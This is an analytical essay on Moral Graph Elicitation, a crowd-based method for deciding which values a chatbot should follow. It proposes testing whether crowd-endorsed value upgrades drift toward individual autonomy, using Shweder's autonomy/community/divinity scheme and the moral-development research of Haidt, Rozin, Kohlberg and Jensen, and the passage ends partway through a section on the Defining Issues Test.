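# Do crowd-endorsed value upgrades move toward individual autonomy? A test using the ethics of autonomy, community and divinity

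## How value upgrades are collected from a crowd

Chatbot developers have to decide how a model should answer moral questions. Some write the principles themselves, and some pay contractors to compare the model's answers. Other researchers want the public to supply the values, so they need a way to handle disagreement. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposed a procedure for this called Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about what matters to them in a given situation and writes up each answer as a short statement called a values card. Participants then judge whether moving from one card to another is a gain in wisdom. Their judgments form a moral graph, a network in which each arrow runs from one values card to another that people consider wiser in some context.

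One arrow in the first such graph concerns parenting. A parent tells ChatGPT that their ten-year-old son refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer, and asks how to make him behave. Some participants wanted the advice to instill discipline, and others wanted it to spark the boy's curiosity. The crowd agreed that someone who moves from discipline to curiosity has become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues treat such agreement as a record of moral learning. A more ordinary explanation, which could produce the same arrow, is that Americans in the 2020s like curiosity better than discipline and said so when asked.

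### From a question to a values card

Klingefjord and colleagues did not simply count votes, because people live in different contexts and revise their values as they learn. A value that suits a single person in a city may not suit someone with a family of twelve in a small town. Averaging would lose both kinds of information and leave what the paper calls the "fat middle of wisdom", when the aim was to find its forward edge. The design therefore depends on recognizing improvements in values when people report them.

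The procedure starts with a scenario, which is a message with no obvious right answer that a user might send to a chatbot. In the first trial's three scenarios, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, the parent asks about the homework, and a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. Each participant picks one scenario and tells an interviewing chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, what ChatGPT should consider when it replies.

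Most people begin with a rule, a goal or a slogan, and the interviewer has instructions to look for the value behind it. It can ask what the participant pays attention to when making similar choices, or what good thing the rule is meant to protect. If that fails, it can ask for a story from the participant's own life or about someone they admire. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants arrived at a card. One began by saying that abortion is murder and ended with a card titled "Religious Adherence", which she accepted on the condition that it applied only to fellow Christians.

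The interviewer looks for values, which the paper, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, defines as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend will check that it is open and that it allows an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because it is part of what the person cares about in the friendship. A values card lists several such criteria under a title and a one-line summary. Honesty can therefore appear on several different cards, since one person attends to the strength of the evidence, another to how the listener might misread the words, and a third to whether the words feel true to say. In a short talk with the same title as the paper, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, the speaker tells the audience to ignore a card's title and summary, which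 a model generates, and to look at the list. Anyone who sorts cards by the kind of moral reason they contain should do the same.

Many participants say nearly the same thing, so the system merges duplicates. Before it shows a participant a new card, it searches the existing pool for cards with similar lists, and a language model judges whether any of them is the same value. Under the written standard, two cards match only if a person following one list would attend to exactly the same things as a person following the other, and the participants the cards came from would regard any remaining difference as an oversight. When there is a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits. Otherwise the new card joins the pool. When asked afterwards, 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well.

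### From two cards to an arrow

In the paper's technical sense, a person considers value A "wiser" than value B in some context if, having learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. This can happen because A clarifies what was really important about B, or because A balances B against other values that matter.

The idea of clarifying comes from Taylor, who describes a person correcting an error or omission in an earlier outlook and calls the result an "epistemic gain". The idea of balancing comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two conflicting values may both fall under a more comprehensive one, which settles when each should take priority. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of honesty and tact, where respect for the listener can explain when to be blunt and when to hold back.

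This definition of wisdom needs no ultimate principle. Two people who would never agree on whether morality rests on happiness or on God's commands might still agree that a particular step was an improvement, and Taylor thinks that much moral reasoning works by comparing positions in this local way. But the definition only covers what it means for a person to *consider* one value wiser than another, and leaves open whether the person is right. A community could take a series of steps that each felt like clarification to its members, while outsiders thought it was gradually forgetting something.

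Klingefjord and colleagues try to screen out changes of taste by distinguishing a gain in wisdom from a "shift in focus", in which a person decides that a different good matters more. In the parenting scenario, participants judged neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment to be better, because the two serve different goods. According to the paper, discipline and curiosity both serve a sense of achievement, and curiosity serves it more effectively. That comparison depends heavily on how the shared good is defined. If it were respect for one's parents, discipline might well serve it better.

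Participants do not work from the definition directly. They read a transition story, which GPT-4 writes in several steps. The model first groups cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other. For a pair of cards it then states what both values were really about, what the move clarified about the first one, and how each item on the first card's list changed. Out of this comes a short first-person story. In the case of discipline and curiosity, the narrator used to live by routines and felt exhausted, then got talking with a friend about astronomy and found that hours of reading took no effort at all. (The narrator is not a parent. The context attached to the story is "when motivation is an issue".)

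The participant sees the story beside the two cards and says whether the person in it became wiser. The paper lists three possible answers: yes, no and not sure. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier account of the same trial, from October 2023, adds a fourth, that the two values are unrelated or parallel. Each participant judges three stories, which the system selects because they are close to the participant's own card. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that participants may not mean by "wiser" what the definition means, and that a convincing story might sway them.

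The two accounts also give different thresholds for drawing an arrow. In the paper, an arrow appears if a majority agrees that one value is wiser than the other in the given context. The Meaning Alignment Institute describes a stricter rule, which discards an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way, or if the answers are widely scattered. Under either rule, contested moves get no arrow, so the graph shows only the moves on which the crowd largely agreed.

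Arrows alone do not say which card should guide a model, so Klingefjord and colleagues rank the cards in each context with PageRank, an algorithm that Larry Page and colleagues devised for ranking web pages. In its usual form every card starts with a small equal share of the score and passes most of what it has along its outgoing arrows:

score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × the sum, over every card u with an arrow to v, of score(u)/(number of arrows leaving u)

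Here N is the number of cards and d is a constant, typically 0.85. In a constructed example with three cards, people judged A wiser than B and D wiser than A. If cards with no outgoing arrow share their score evenly among all the cards, B gets about 18% of the total, A 34% and D 47%. A and D each received one arrow, but D scores higher because its arrow came from a card that had itself received one. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to name the best person they know and then following the chain of referrals.

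The method assumes that judgments of wisdom carry over, so that if D improves on A and A improves on B, then D improves on B. According to the paper, this seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research. If many arrows lean slightly the same way and form chains, the top of the ranking can lean much further than the typical arrow, so any test of direction needs to measure arrows and rankings separately.

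The paper's evidence for PageRank can be interpreted in two ways. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to know whether the ranking brings out expertise, and for the abortion scenario they counted as experts the women who had had or had considered an abortion. They found 60 such conversations. The most common card among them was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22%. As more participants took part, this card rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a count of direct votes. This result would be expected if the method surfaces expertise, but also if the crowd favors autonomy, and a single card in a single scenario is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

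### The trial with 500 Americans

OpenAI paid for the trial through its program for public input into AI, which gave $100,000 to each of ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024). Klingefjord and Edelman's team recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and balanced them by age, sex and political affiliation to match the United States. The median participant finished in 15 minutes. After merging, the graph had 85 values cards and 100 arrows.

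The graph was remarkably consistent. Klingefjord and colleagues found one small cycle, a loop in which following the arrows leads back to the starting card, and they ignored its arrows when they computed the rankings. The consistency is a little less impressive because the graph is sparse. With 100 arrows among 85 cards, the average card connects to only two or three others, which leaves few chances for a cycle to form. In the October 2023 report, 71 candidate arrows had enough votes to consider, and the team removed 2 of them because people disagreed about the direction. The 71 and the 100 cannot be the same set, so anyone who analyzes the published data should say which version they used.

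The figure that bears most directly on wisdom is 89%, but the paper describes it in more than one way. According to an appendix, the team asked people whose value had come out as less wise whether they endorsed the wiser value over their own, and 89% did. In the main text, the question is milder: participants saw their own card between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their card had ended up in a fair position. The abstract also refers to fairness, as do Edelman and colleagues in their 2025 account of the result.

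The difference matters because it is much easier to agree that one's card has a fair place in the network than to prefer the value that beat it. Someone might accept the placement while keeping the old value. If nine in ten people look at the value that beat theirs and prefer it, that is decent evidence that the arrows track what people themselves recognize as an improvement. The appendix refers back to the main text for its figure, so there was probably only one question, and the fairness wording is the safer one to rely on.

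The trial's main safeguard against a one-sided sample was party balance. The Meaning Alignment Institute found cases in which a Republican and a Democrat voted for different values and then both judged a third value wiser than either. These cases are evidence against the graph reflecting only one party's values. They don't rule out that it reflects an outlook both parties share, and a preference for curiosity over discipline might easily be one.

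Klingefjord and colleagues used an American sample because of cost, and they say it remains to be seen how well the process works in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. The October report is more hopeful, arguing that much apparent disagreement about values is an illusion that comes from asking people about slogans. Its example is the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith, but not what ways of living they think faith or science protects. The institute suspects that there might be much more agreement if the survey asked this. The institute may be right, but a sample from one country can't show whether people in different countries would agree more.

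### What has followed

In October 2023 the institute planned to settle the matter with a second graph, built from 100 scenarios with participants from around the world. It estimated that recruitment and computing would cost $50,000. The work that followed used synthetic data instead. *Wise AI*, Klingefjord's grant proposal on the funding site Manifund, described the next step as generating this data from the same theories of moral learning and training an open model on it. The institute's project page, *Research Applications*, lists a large moral graph in progress and calls it synthetic. The model came out in 2024. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, its training data consisted of artificial conversations in which a chain of prompts was used to work out which considerations mattered. The model therefore adds no new evidence about which moves a crowd endorses.

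In July 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute announced a wider program in *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, with the aim of aligning institutions such as markets and governments along with AI systems. Edelman and colleagues argue for the program in a paper that calls for richer representations of value than preference rankings or plain text, and they present the trial with 500 Americans as an example of how to build one. They describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical" and list as an open question whether Moral Graph Elicitation can scale to larger and more diverse populations. In February 2026 the institute's *Model Integrity and Character* again argued for structured values, this time in a discussion of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, but reported no new graph.

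There seems to be no second moral graph from a crowd, and none from outside the United States. No title in the Meaning Alignment Institute's list of posts up to February 2026 suggests one. Youngsam Chun presented a framework called MORAL-GRAPH in Munich in May 2026, but the abstract in *Dr. Youngsam Chun Presents at the 2026 The Responsible AI Forum (TRAIF)* (IEAI, 2026) is about how language models encode moral values internally, so the framework appears to share only the name.

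A global run would be harder than the budget suggests. OpenAI reported that most of its ten teams had serious difficulty recruiting people across the digital divide, and that some found their online recruits unusually optimistic about AI. Many teams also found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. Klingefjord and colleagues would presumably reply that values cards capture something steadier than opinion. Repeating the trial with a new American sample would be a cheap way to test this.

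### The test

The evidence so far is one graph from one country. The institute released its data, so outsiders can examine which way the arrows point. They could, for example, sort the cards by the anthropologist Richard Shweder's three ethics, which divide moral reasons into those about individuals and their choices (autonomy), duty and hierarchy within a group (community), and sacred order (divinity). No one appears to have published a moral graph sorted this way.

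The test has three questions. The first is whether there is a drift, meaning a net movement of endorsed upgrades toward autonomy and away from the other two ethics. Coding and counting the arrows can answer this, though 100 is a small number. The second is what produces the drift, if there is one. The sample's culture is an obvious candidate, but the interviewer, the stories and the choice of scenarios could each tilt the result before anyone votes. The third is what a drift would show. Someone who thinks that moral growth leads toward individual autonomy will expect a crowd with good judgment to produce one and will see no bias in it, while someone who lives by duty or by sacred law may see the same arrows as a loss.

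## Shweder's three ethics and the studies behind them

Shweder, of the University of Chicago, developed his three ethics from interviews in an Indian temple town, during a long argument with American developmental psychologists over what counts as a moral question. The psychologists held that morality everywhere is about harm, rights and justice, while Shweder held that these are only one part of morality, the part that Western secular societies have developed furthest. A crowd that moves from duty toward individual welfare is getting closer to what morality is about if the psychologists are right, but if Shweder is right, it is moving from one part of morality to another, and someone still has to show that the move is an improvement.

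### Three pictures of a person

Each ethic rests on a different idea of what a person is. In the Ethic of Autonomy, a person is an individual with needs and preferences. According to *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993), moral rules in this ethic are meant to increase people's choice and control. People who reason this way usually appeal to harm, rights, fairness and freedom, and the wrongs they condemn usually have an individual victim, such as a blind person whose purse is stolen. The name is a little misleading, because the ethic also covers concern for other people's pain. A values card about noticing when a stranger is suffering would fit here as well as one about making one's own choices.

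In the Ethic of Community, a person holds a position in a larger group, such as daughter, employee or citizen. People aim to fulfil the duties of their position and keep the group in good order, and they appeal to loyalty, respect for authority and the group's honor. *The CAD Triad Hypothesis* (Rozin, Lowery and colleagues, 1999) gives examples of violations, such as an employee openly criticizing the boss and a person staying away from their own mother's funeral. A duty belongs to this ethic when it comes with a role. A son owes his mother respect because he is her son, whatever either of them would prefer. Hierarchy belongs here because many roles are ranked, and the lower role requires deference. The duty not to hit people comes with no particular role and is meant to protect individuals, so it falls under Autonomy.

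In the Ethic of Divinity, a person is a spiritual being who can become purer or more degraded. The goal is to protect the soul and the world from defilement and to come closer to the divine. People appeal to sin, scripture, sanctity and the natural order. Someone can do wrong by secretly eating a forbidden food without harming anyone or neglecting a role, so sanctity doesn't fit under either of the other two ethics. Haidt and colleagues remark that such reasoning sounds strange, and hardly moral, to members of modern Western societies. It is highly developed, though, in Hindu rules of purity and in the food and sex taboos of Leviticus.

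Community and Divinity can be hard to separate. Caste gives people ranked roles, so a rule about how a low-caste man should behave toward a Brahman looks like Community, but a believer may defend it by appealing to purity. Classifying the rule requires knowing the believer's reason for it.

Shweder thinks that all three ethics occur everywhere, in different proportions. Shweder (2011) calls his general position "universalism without the uniformity" to distance himself from radical relativism. On this view, people share a capacity for all three kinds of reasoning, and each society develops some more than others. Haidt and colleagues compare this to language, where linguists have built general theories even though languages vary.

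### Bhubaneswar and Hyde Park

The study that began the argument borrowed its method from Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist on the other side. Turiel had found that American children as young as five can tell moral rules from social conventions. They say that hitting another child would be wrong in any country, even if adults allowed it. They also say that wearing ordinary clothes to a school with a uniform is wrong, but would be fine at a school with different rules. Turiel argued that children can tell the difference because they see that hitting hurts someone and wearing ordinary clothes does not.

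Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller put questions of this kind to adults of both sexes and children aged five to thirteen in India and the United States. They published the results as *Culture and moral development* in 1987 and again in 1990. One group came from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar, an orthodox Hindu temple town in the state of Orissa. The other came from Judeo-Christian families in Hyde Park, the secular neighborhood around the University of Chicago.

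The researchers used 39 short cases. Some described breaches of rules particular to India, such as a widow eating fish, someone eating beef, or an eldest son having his hair cut the day after his father's death. Others described acts that could happen in either place, such as someone ignoring an accident victim, a father breaking a promise to his son, or a person cutting in line for a movie. Participants said how serious each act was, whether people could change the rule, and whether the act would still be wrong elsewhere.

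All the Indian groups, high caste and low, treated the rules about food, clothing and sex roles as universal moral obligations. The Americans judged some of them to be mere conventions. People in Bhubaneswar also rated many breaches of what Turiel would call convention as more serious than breaches of what he would call morality. Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller concluded that their Indian participants made little or no use of the idea of a social convention and saw the social order as a moral order whose practices were not open to change. Haidt (1992) argues in *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture* that if they were right, Turiel's distinction between morality and convention might be part of the ideology of particular societies, and children elsewhere might never make it.

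Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied in 1987 with two objections. The first was about method. Even the Americans in Shweder's study had made few judgments of convention, whereas Turiel's studies of Americans repeatedly found many. Perhaps Shweder's questions led everyone to give moral answers, and different questions would have revealed some conventional thinking in Bhubaneswar too. The second objection was more damaging, because it would apply even if the questions had been perfect.

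### The widow and the fish

A rule against widows eating fish looks arbitrary to an American. In Bhubaneswar, people believe that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Turiel, Killen and Helwig pointed out that both groups would presumably agree that it is wrong to insult one's spouse. They disagree about whether a dead spouse can take offense and what fish does to the body. The same argument applies to the son's haircut, if people in the town believe that it makes his father's soul suffer. Much of the moral difference between the two places might then be a difference in factual belief, and morality could be about harm in both.

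How widely the objection applies depends on why a person condemns the widow. The next three paragraphs use invented reasons to show what each ethic would contribute.

People could use the Ethic of Autonomy either to condemn the widow or to defend her. A critic could argue that her meal will hurt her husband's spirit, and that he is an individual with a claim not to be hurt. A defender could argue that she is a hungry adult with the right to decide what she eats.

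Within the Ethic of Community, the complaint is that a widow is still her husband's wife, and that abstaining is part of her duty to him and his family. A defender might answer that her main duty now is to bring up his children and that she needs her strength for it.

Under the Ethic of Divinity, the widow should not eat fish because it stirs the passions and pulls her away from the pure life a widow ought to lead, whether or not anyone finds out. Her defender might say that God looks at her devotion and cares little about her diet.

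The factual-belief objection is strong against the complaint about the husband's spirit. It is much weaker against the other two complaints, since a neighbor could stop believing that spirits take offense and still think the widow was failing in her role or defiling herself. The case also shows that people can drop the rule without changing their ethic. A villager who learns that fish has no effect on desire may let widows eat it and keep all her values. If she still believes that fish is dangerous but decides that a widow's choices are her own, her ethic has changed. An arrow in a moral graph could come from either a change in factual belief or a change in ethic.

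Shweder in effect replied with the three-ethics scheme, which he first set out in 1990. As Haidt summarizes it, two of the three codes have nothing to do with harm, rights or justice, and the code of community requires duty and respect regardless of the consequences for anyone's welfare. On this account, Turiel's definition of morality as justice, rights and welfare covers only the Ethic of Autonomy. Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller had also deliberately chosen cases like the widow's to show that people can treat food and dress as moral matters.

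A further difficulty for Turiel is that some of these "factual" beliefs are about what a person is. A doctor could investigate whether fish increases desire, but not whether a dead husband can be wronged. The three ethics were meant to distinguish answers to that second sort of question. Rozin and colleagues ask whether a person's rights extend to their ancestors, to their body after death, or to their soul. Anyone who stretches harm to cover all of these can describe every moral rule as a rule against harm, but the claim that morality is always about harm then becomes very hard to test.

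### Where the number three comes from

Shweder, Much, Mahapatra and Park published the fullest version of the scheme in 1997. They worked from Hindu Indians' explanations of why various acts were right or wrong. According to Rozin and colleagues, they applied a hierarchical cluster analysis to the themes in these explanations. This method usually starts with each theme in its own group and joins the two most similar, for instance two that tend to appear in the same explanations. It then keeps joining the most similar groups until all the themes form one tree, whose main branches show which themes go together.

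The analysis produced three main clusters. In his lecture slides on disgust, Rozin lists the central ideas of each: harm, rights and justice for Autonomy; duty, hierarchy and interdependence for Community; and sacred order, natural order and purity for Divinity. The Autonomy cluster, though found in a Hindu population, looks very much like the morality that Turiel described in American children. Haidt and colleagues report that Shweder's Indian participants talked easily and often in all three ways, which fits the idea that the ethics coexist within one society and even within one person.

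The evidence for the clusters is stronger than the evidence that there are exactly three, because a tree of this kind can usually be read at several levels and the analyst decides where to stop. The explanations also came from one population, and Rozin and colleagues say it remains to be shown whether moral concerns cluster in the same way in all cultures. The analysis is useful for sorting values cards mainly because it grouped reasons rather than acts, and the items on a card are much closer to reasons.

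### Harmless but offensive acts

Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias designed their 1993 study with Turiel's objections in mind. They wanted acts that nearly everyone would find offensive and that hurt nobody, so that beliefs about harm could not explain any differences. They wrote five stories. A woman cuts up her old national flag and uses the rags to clean her bathroom. A son promises his dying mother to visit her grave every week, and then doesn't because he is busy. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A man buys a dead chicken, has sex with it, cooks it and eats it. (Only the adults heard the last one.)

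The researchers interviewed 360 people in three cities: Recife in the poor northeast of Brazil, Porto Alegre in the richer south, and Philadelphia. In each city they recruited 30 adults and 30 children of high socioeconomic status, and the same number of each of low status. The adults were 19 to 26 years old and the children 10 to 12. After each story the interviewer asked whether the act was wrong and why, whether it hurt anyone, whether it would bother the participant to see it, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. The last question was about two foreign countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do. Participants who said one of the two customs was bad were treating the act as universally wrong.

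The table gives the adults' results from Haidt and colleagues, in percentages. The second column of figures counts only cases where the participant said the act would bother them and that it hurt nobody.

| Adults | Universally wrong | Universally wrong, harmless and offensive cases only | Autonomy reasons | Community reasons | Divinity reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low status | 70 | 76 | 15 | 29 | 7 |
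| Recife, high status | 26 | 33 | 37 | 21 | 12 |
| Porto Alegre, low status | 64 | 79 | 23 | 32 | 14 |
| Porto Alegre, high status | 29 | 28 | 39 | 22 | 14 |
| Philadelphia, low status | 63 | 60 | 16 | 31 | 16 |
| Philadelphia, high status | 14 | 10 | 59 | 11 | 9 |

The differences do not shrink or vanish in the second column, as they should if people moralized these acts only because they thought someone got hurt. Adults mentioned some possible harm in 38% of cases, mostly to the person doing the act, but the rate did not differ significantly between cities or classes. Philadelphians were the most likely to say that the acts would bother them, yet the students among them were the least likely to condemn the acts, so the permissive groups were not simply less bothered by them.

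Social class made the largest difference. College students in Philadelphia gave answers closer to those of college students in Brazil than to those of poorer people in their own city. Among the adults, city had a significant effect on universal judgments only after the researchers removed the cases that participants saw as harmful or inoffensive. Among the children, both city and class had clear effects. On the stories that both groups heard, children treated 69% of the cases as universally wrong, compared with 39% for adults. A later study of 144 children, *Moral reasoning among children in India*, found a similar class difference, with high-status children using the Ethic of Autonomy more than low-status children.

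The high-status adults in all three cities were students at the researchers' own universities. In Philadelphia they were all White, and the low-status adults were all Black and mostly Baptist, so class there overlaps with race, religion and education. Haidt and colleagues accept this. They treat class as a label for different communities within a city and did not try to isolate money or schooling as the cause. Whatever its cause, the class result matters for the moral graph trial, which balanced its sample by age, sex and party but could still have had too many people from one class.

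The reasons people gave were consistent with their judgments. Haidt sorted the justifications by Shweder's three codes, and a second coder agreed with him closely (kappa = 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Philadelphia students relied on Autonomy in 59% of their justifications. Each of the low-status adult groups used Community more than Autonomy, and many of their other answers restated the rule, such as "Because it's wrong to eat your dog." Divinity was rare except in the chicken case, where it was the most common kind of reason.

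These figures probably understate the differences because the researchers, to be fair to Turiel, counted any mention of harm as Autonomy. A person in Bhubaneswar who objected that the fish would offend the husband's spirit would be coded under Autonomy, as would a Philadelphia student who defended the widow's right to choose.

Haidt and colleagues also compared how well people's answers about harm and about being bothered predicted whether they would condemn an act universally. In the four most permissive groups, the answer about harm matched the person's judgment in 66% of cases and the answer about being bothered in 55%. In the seven groups that mostly moralized, being bothered was the better predictor, matching in 70% of cases compared with 56% for harm. Some participants seemed to look for a harm to justify a conviction they already had, such as a child who explained hesitantly that the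 flag might clog the drain.

This evidence favors Shweder on the main point. Beliefs about harm can explain particular cases, and may well explain the widow's, but they do not explain why poorer adults in all three cities condemned acts they called harmless. A defender of the harm-based view could still argue that people sense a harm and fail to report it. An article in The Psychologist presents a similar theory, in which moral outrage is greatest when a powerful "thinking doer" hurts a vulnerable "feeler". Such a theory can account for people who condemn an act while saying that it hurt nobody, but only by discounting what they say. The moral graph is built from people's own accounts of their values, so an analyst who discounted those accounts would have little left to sort.

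Turiel's side has a stronger case when it questions whether a culture has a single moral outlook. Wainryb, in *Moral Development in Culture* (2005), argues that cultural psychologists exaggerate how much the members of a society agree, and that people with more or less power in the same society often see its practices differently. She cites a 2002 meta-analysis that found no large or systematic differences between supposedly individualistic and collectivistic societies. The class differences in Brazil and Philadelphia support her argument. Haidt notes on his website that he found much more variation within the two nations than between them.

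### Contempt, anger and disgust

Rozin and colleagues tested whether the three ethics correspond to three emotions that people feel toward wrongdoers. They predicted contempt for violations of Community, anger for violations of Autonomy and disgust for violations of Divinity, and called this the CAD hypothesis because each emotion shares its first letter with its ethic. Students in Philadelphia and Hiroshima read short descriptions of situations and chose the facial expression or emotion word that best fitted an onlooker. The analysis used 27 situations, of which 12 were violations of Community, 10 of Autonomy and 5 of Divinity.

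The predicted emotion was the most popular choice in all 12 comparisons (three ethics, two countries, faces and words). Americans chose a contemptuous face for 66% of the Community violations, an angry face for 57% of the Autonomy violations and a disgusted face for 71% of the Divinity violations. Japanese students chose the predicted face 53% of the time for each ethic. Both groups chose the word "contempt" for Community violations much less often than the contemptuous face, at 28% for Americans and 26% for Japanese students, who used its Japanese equivalent. When 20 other Americans posed an expression for each situation, their facial movements also mostly followed the predicted pattern.

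A second part of the study was less encouraging. The researchers gave 36 American and 100 Japanese students a one-paragraph description of each ethic and asked which one each situation violated. On average, only 43% of the Americans and 40% of the Japanese chose the most popular answer for a situation. Students in both countries most often chose Community for cutting in line, which the researchers had considered a plain violation of individual rights. Japanese students also chose Community slightly less often than Americans did, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Rozin and colleagues write that they were "chastened" by the difficulty of finding clear cases.

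Haidt's coders had agreed with each other far more using the same three categories. They had the advantage of knowing the scheme well and following fixed rules. They were also sorting sentences in which people explained their reasoning, while Rozin's students were given only an act and had to guess what was wrong with it.

Later work has weakened the link between Divinity and disgust. Rozin's five Divinity cases included eating rotten meat, biting into an apple with a worm in it and touching a corpse, all of which would disgust people with no religious or moral views. Rozin and his colleagues listed the choice of these cases among the weaknesses of their 1999 paper. *CAD or MAD?* (2014) used violations of the divinity code that carried no risk of infection, and found that people responded mainly with anger. In *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?*, participants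 rated violations of autonomy as more disgusting, and more tainting to the soul, than violations of purity. They typically judged purity violations that posed no health risk to be slightly immoral at most.

These results are a problem for the idea that the mind has a separate compartment for purity, with its own emotion. They are less of a problem for sorting reasons, because calling something a sin gives a different reason from calling it unfair, even if both speakers are angry. But Divinity reasons may be scarce in a moral graph, since most of Rozin's American students did not regard his Divinity cases as moral violations of any kind. If an American crowd produces only a handful of Divinity cards, few arrows can lead away from them, and even a strong movement away from sanctity would be hard to detect.

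## What moral growth looks like in Kohlberg's stages and in Jensen's template

Whether a move from duty toward individual choice counts as progress depends partly on how moral judgment normally matures, and psychologists disagree about that. Lawrence Kohlberg, whose theory dominated the study of moral development in the 1970s, thought the most mature people reason from principles of rights and justice they worked out for themselves. Lene Jensen of Clark University, who worked on the three ethics with Shweder, thinks people usually draw more on the Ethic of Community as they grow up, and in many religious cultures more on the Ethic of Divinity as well. A follower of Kohlberg could welcome a drift toward Autonomy as a sign that the crowd recognizes mature reasoning. If Jensen is right, that drift would be roughly the opposite of how most people develop.

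### From obedience to principle

Kohlberg built on the work of Jean Piaget, a Swiss psychologist who watched children play marbles and asked them where the rules came from. In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget reported that young children treat rules as fixed by parents and other authorities. From middle childhood, they see rules as agreements that players can debate and change. Piaget called the early outlook heteronomous, meaning governed by others, and the later one autonomous. He doubted that children in what he called "primitive" societies would often reach the autonomous outlook, because he thought those societies were too collective and deferential.

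From the late 1950s Kohlberg extended this idea into adulthood. He asked boys, and later men, about dilemmas such as whether Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford that might save his dying wife. Kohlberg cared less about their verdicts than about their reasons, which he sorted into six stages on three levels. The answers in the table are invented.

| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | An invented answer about Heinz |
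|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Avoiding punishment | He shouldn't steal, because he would go to jail |
| Preconventional | 2 | Serving one's interests and making fair trades | He should, if he wants his wife back |
| Conventional | 3 | Being good in the eyes of people close to you | He should, because a good husband would |
| Conventional | 4 | Keeping the law and the social order | He shouldn't, because society needs people to obey the law |
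| Postconventional | 5 | Rights, and rules that people could freely agree on | He should, because a fair law would put life before property |
| Postconventional | 6 | Principles of justice that hold for everyone | He should, even for a stranger, because all lives have equal worth |

Kohlberg claimed that people everywhere move through these stages in order, although many stop before the highest. He also claimed that they ought to advance, because each stage handles moral conflicts better than the one before. His later followers kept this second claim. *Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, published in 2000, describes development as an advance in which "higher is better" in a philosophical and ethical sense.

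Piaget's word "autonomous" can mislead here because it describes how people arrive at a judgment, while Shweder's Ethic of Autonomy describes what their reasons are about. A woman might reason for herself and conclude that her duty to her parents comes first. Piaget would call her autonomous, but her reason belongs to the Ethic of Community.

Under Jensen's coding scheme, Kohlberg's stages also run roughly from Autonomy to Community and back to Autonomy, rather than straight from Community to Autonomy. The scheme counts avoiding punishment, seeking rewards and pursuing one's own interests as Autonomy because they all concern an individual, so most of what Kohlberg placed at the bottom falls there. The conventional stages look mainly like Community, and the postconventional ones, with their rights and equal treatment, look mainly like Autonomy again. Kohlberg and Jensen can thus agree that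 children become less preoccupied with individual wants and more aware of groups. They disagree about what happens after a person has learned to think as a family member and a citizen. The participants in the moral graph trial were adults, so this later period is the relevant one for their arrows.

Kohlberg's scheme has no stage for divinity. He held that morality is independent of religion, though he later speculated about a seventh stage with a religious or cosmic perspective. He would see a drift away from sacred reasons as dropping something that was never central to morality.

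### Which stages turn up around the world

In 1985 the psychologist John Snarey reviewed 45 studies in 27 countries. Nearly everywhere, people went through the early stages in the same order, and they rarely skipped a stage or slipped back. Some people in almost every urban or middle-class sample used postconventional reasons, which belong to the top of the scale, but no one in the traditional village and tribal samples did.

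Harkness, Edwards and Super (1981) had already described this gap. Drawing on studies from Kenya and elsewhere, they noted that traditional adults in small, face-to-face communities did not show Stages 5 and 6, and that Stage 4 was not their main way of reasoning either. This makes sense if the stages partly reflect what people need. Villagers who settle a quarrel among neighbors have little use for a theory of how strangers can live together under impersonal law. Their reasoning may suit their circumstances, in which case it would be odd to call it immature.

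Snarey thought the scoring was also at fault. Kohlberg's manual took its examples of principled reasoning largely from Western moral philosophy and could miss principles centered on the community, such as those Snarey heard from members of Israeli kibbutzim. A textbook page from Maricopa Community Colleges, *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg's Theory*, similarly argues that the highest level conflicts with collectivist values because it puts individual principles above tradition and law.

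Defenders of the theory have good evidence for its lower half. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, concluded that the criteria for a strict sequence of stages hold across cultures. In 2007 John Gibbs and colleagues reviewed 75 studies from 23 countries and also found a common movement from superficial, self-interested reasons toward reasons about relationships and society. But the studies used a questionnaire that scored only the first four stages, and Gibbs regards Stages 3 and 4 as already mature. The review therefore supports the move away from self-interest but provides little evidence about whether people should then move from group norms to individual rights. Calling a drift from Community to Autonomy "growth" relies on the part of Kohlberg's theory with the weakest support across cultures.

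### Answering as a radical

Even within Western countries, the top stages might measure a person's politics. British psychologists Emler, Renwick and Malone tested this in 1983 with the Defining Issues Test, a written test based on Kohlberg's stages. *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies* (Narvaez, Getz and colleagues, 1999) describes the test as six dilemmas, each followed by a list of considerations that participants rate and rank by importance. The main score is the percentage of postconventional considerations that a person prefers.

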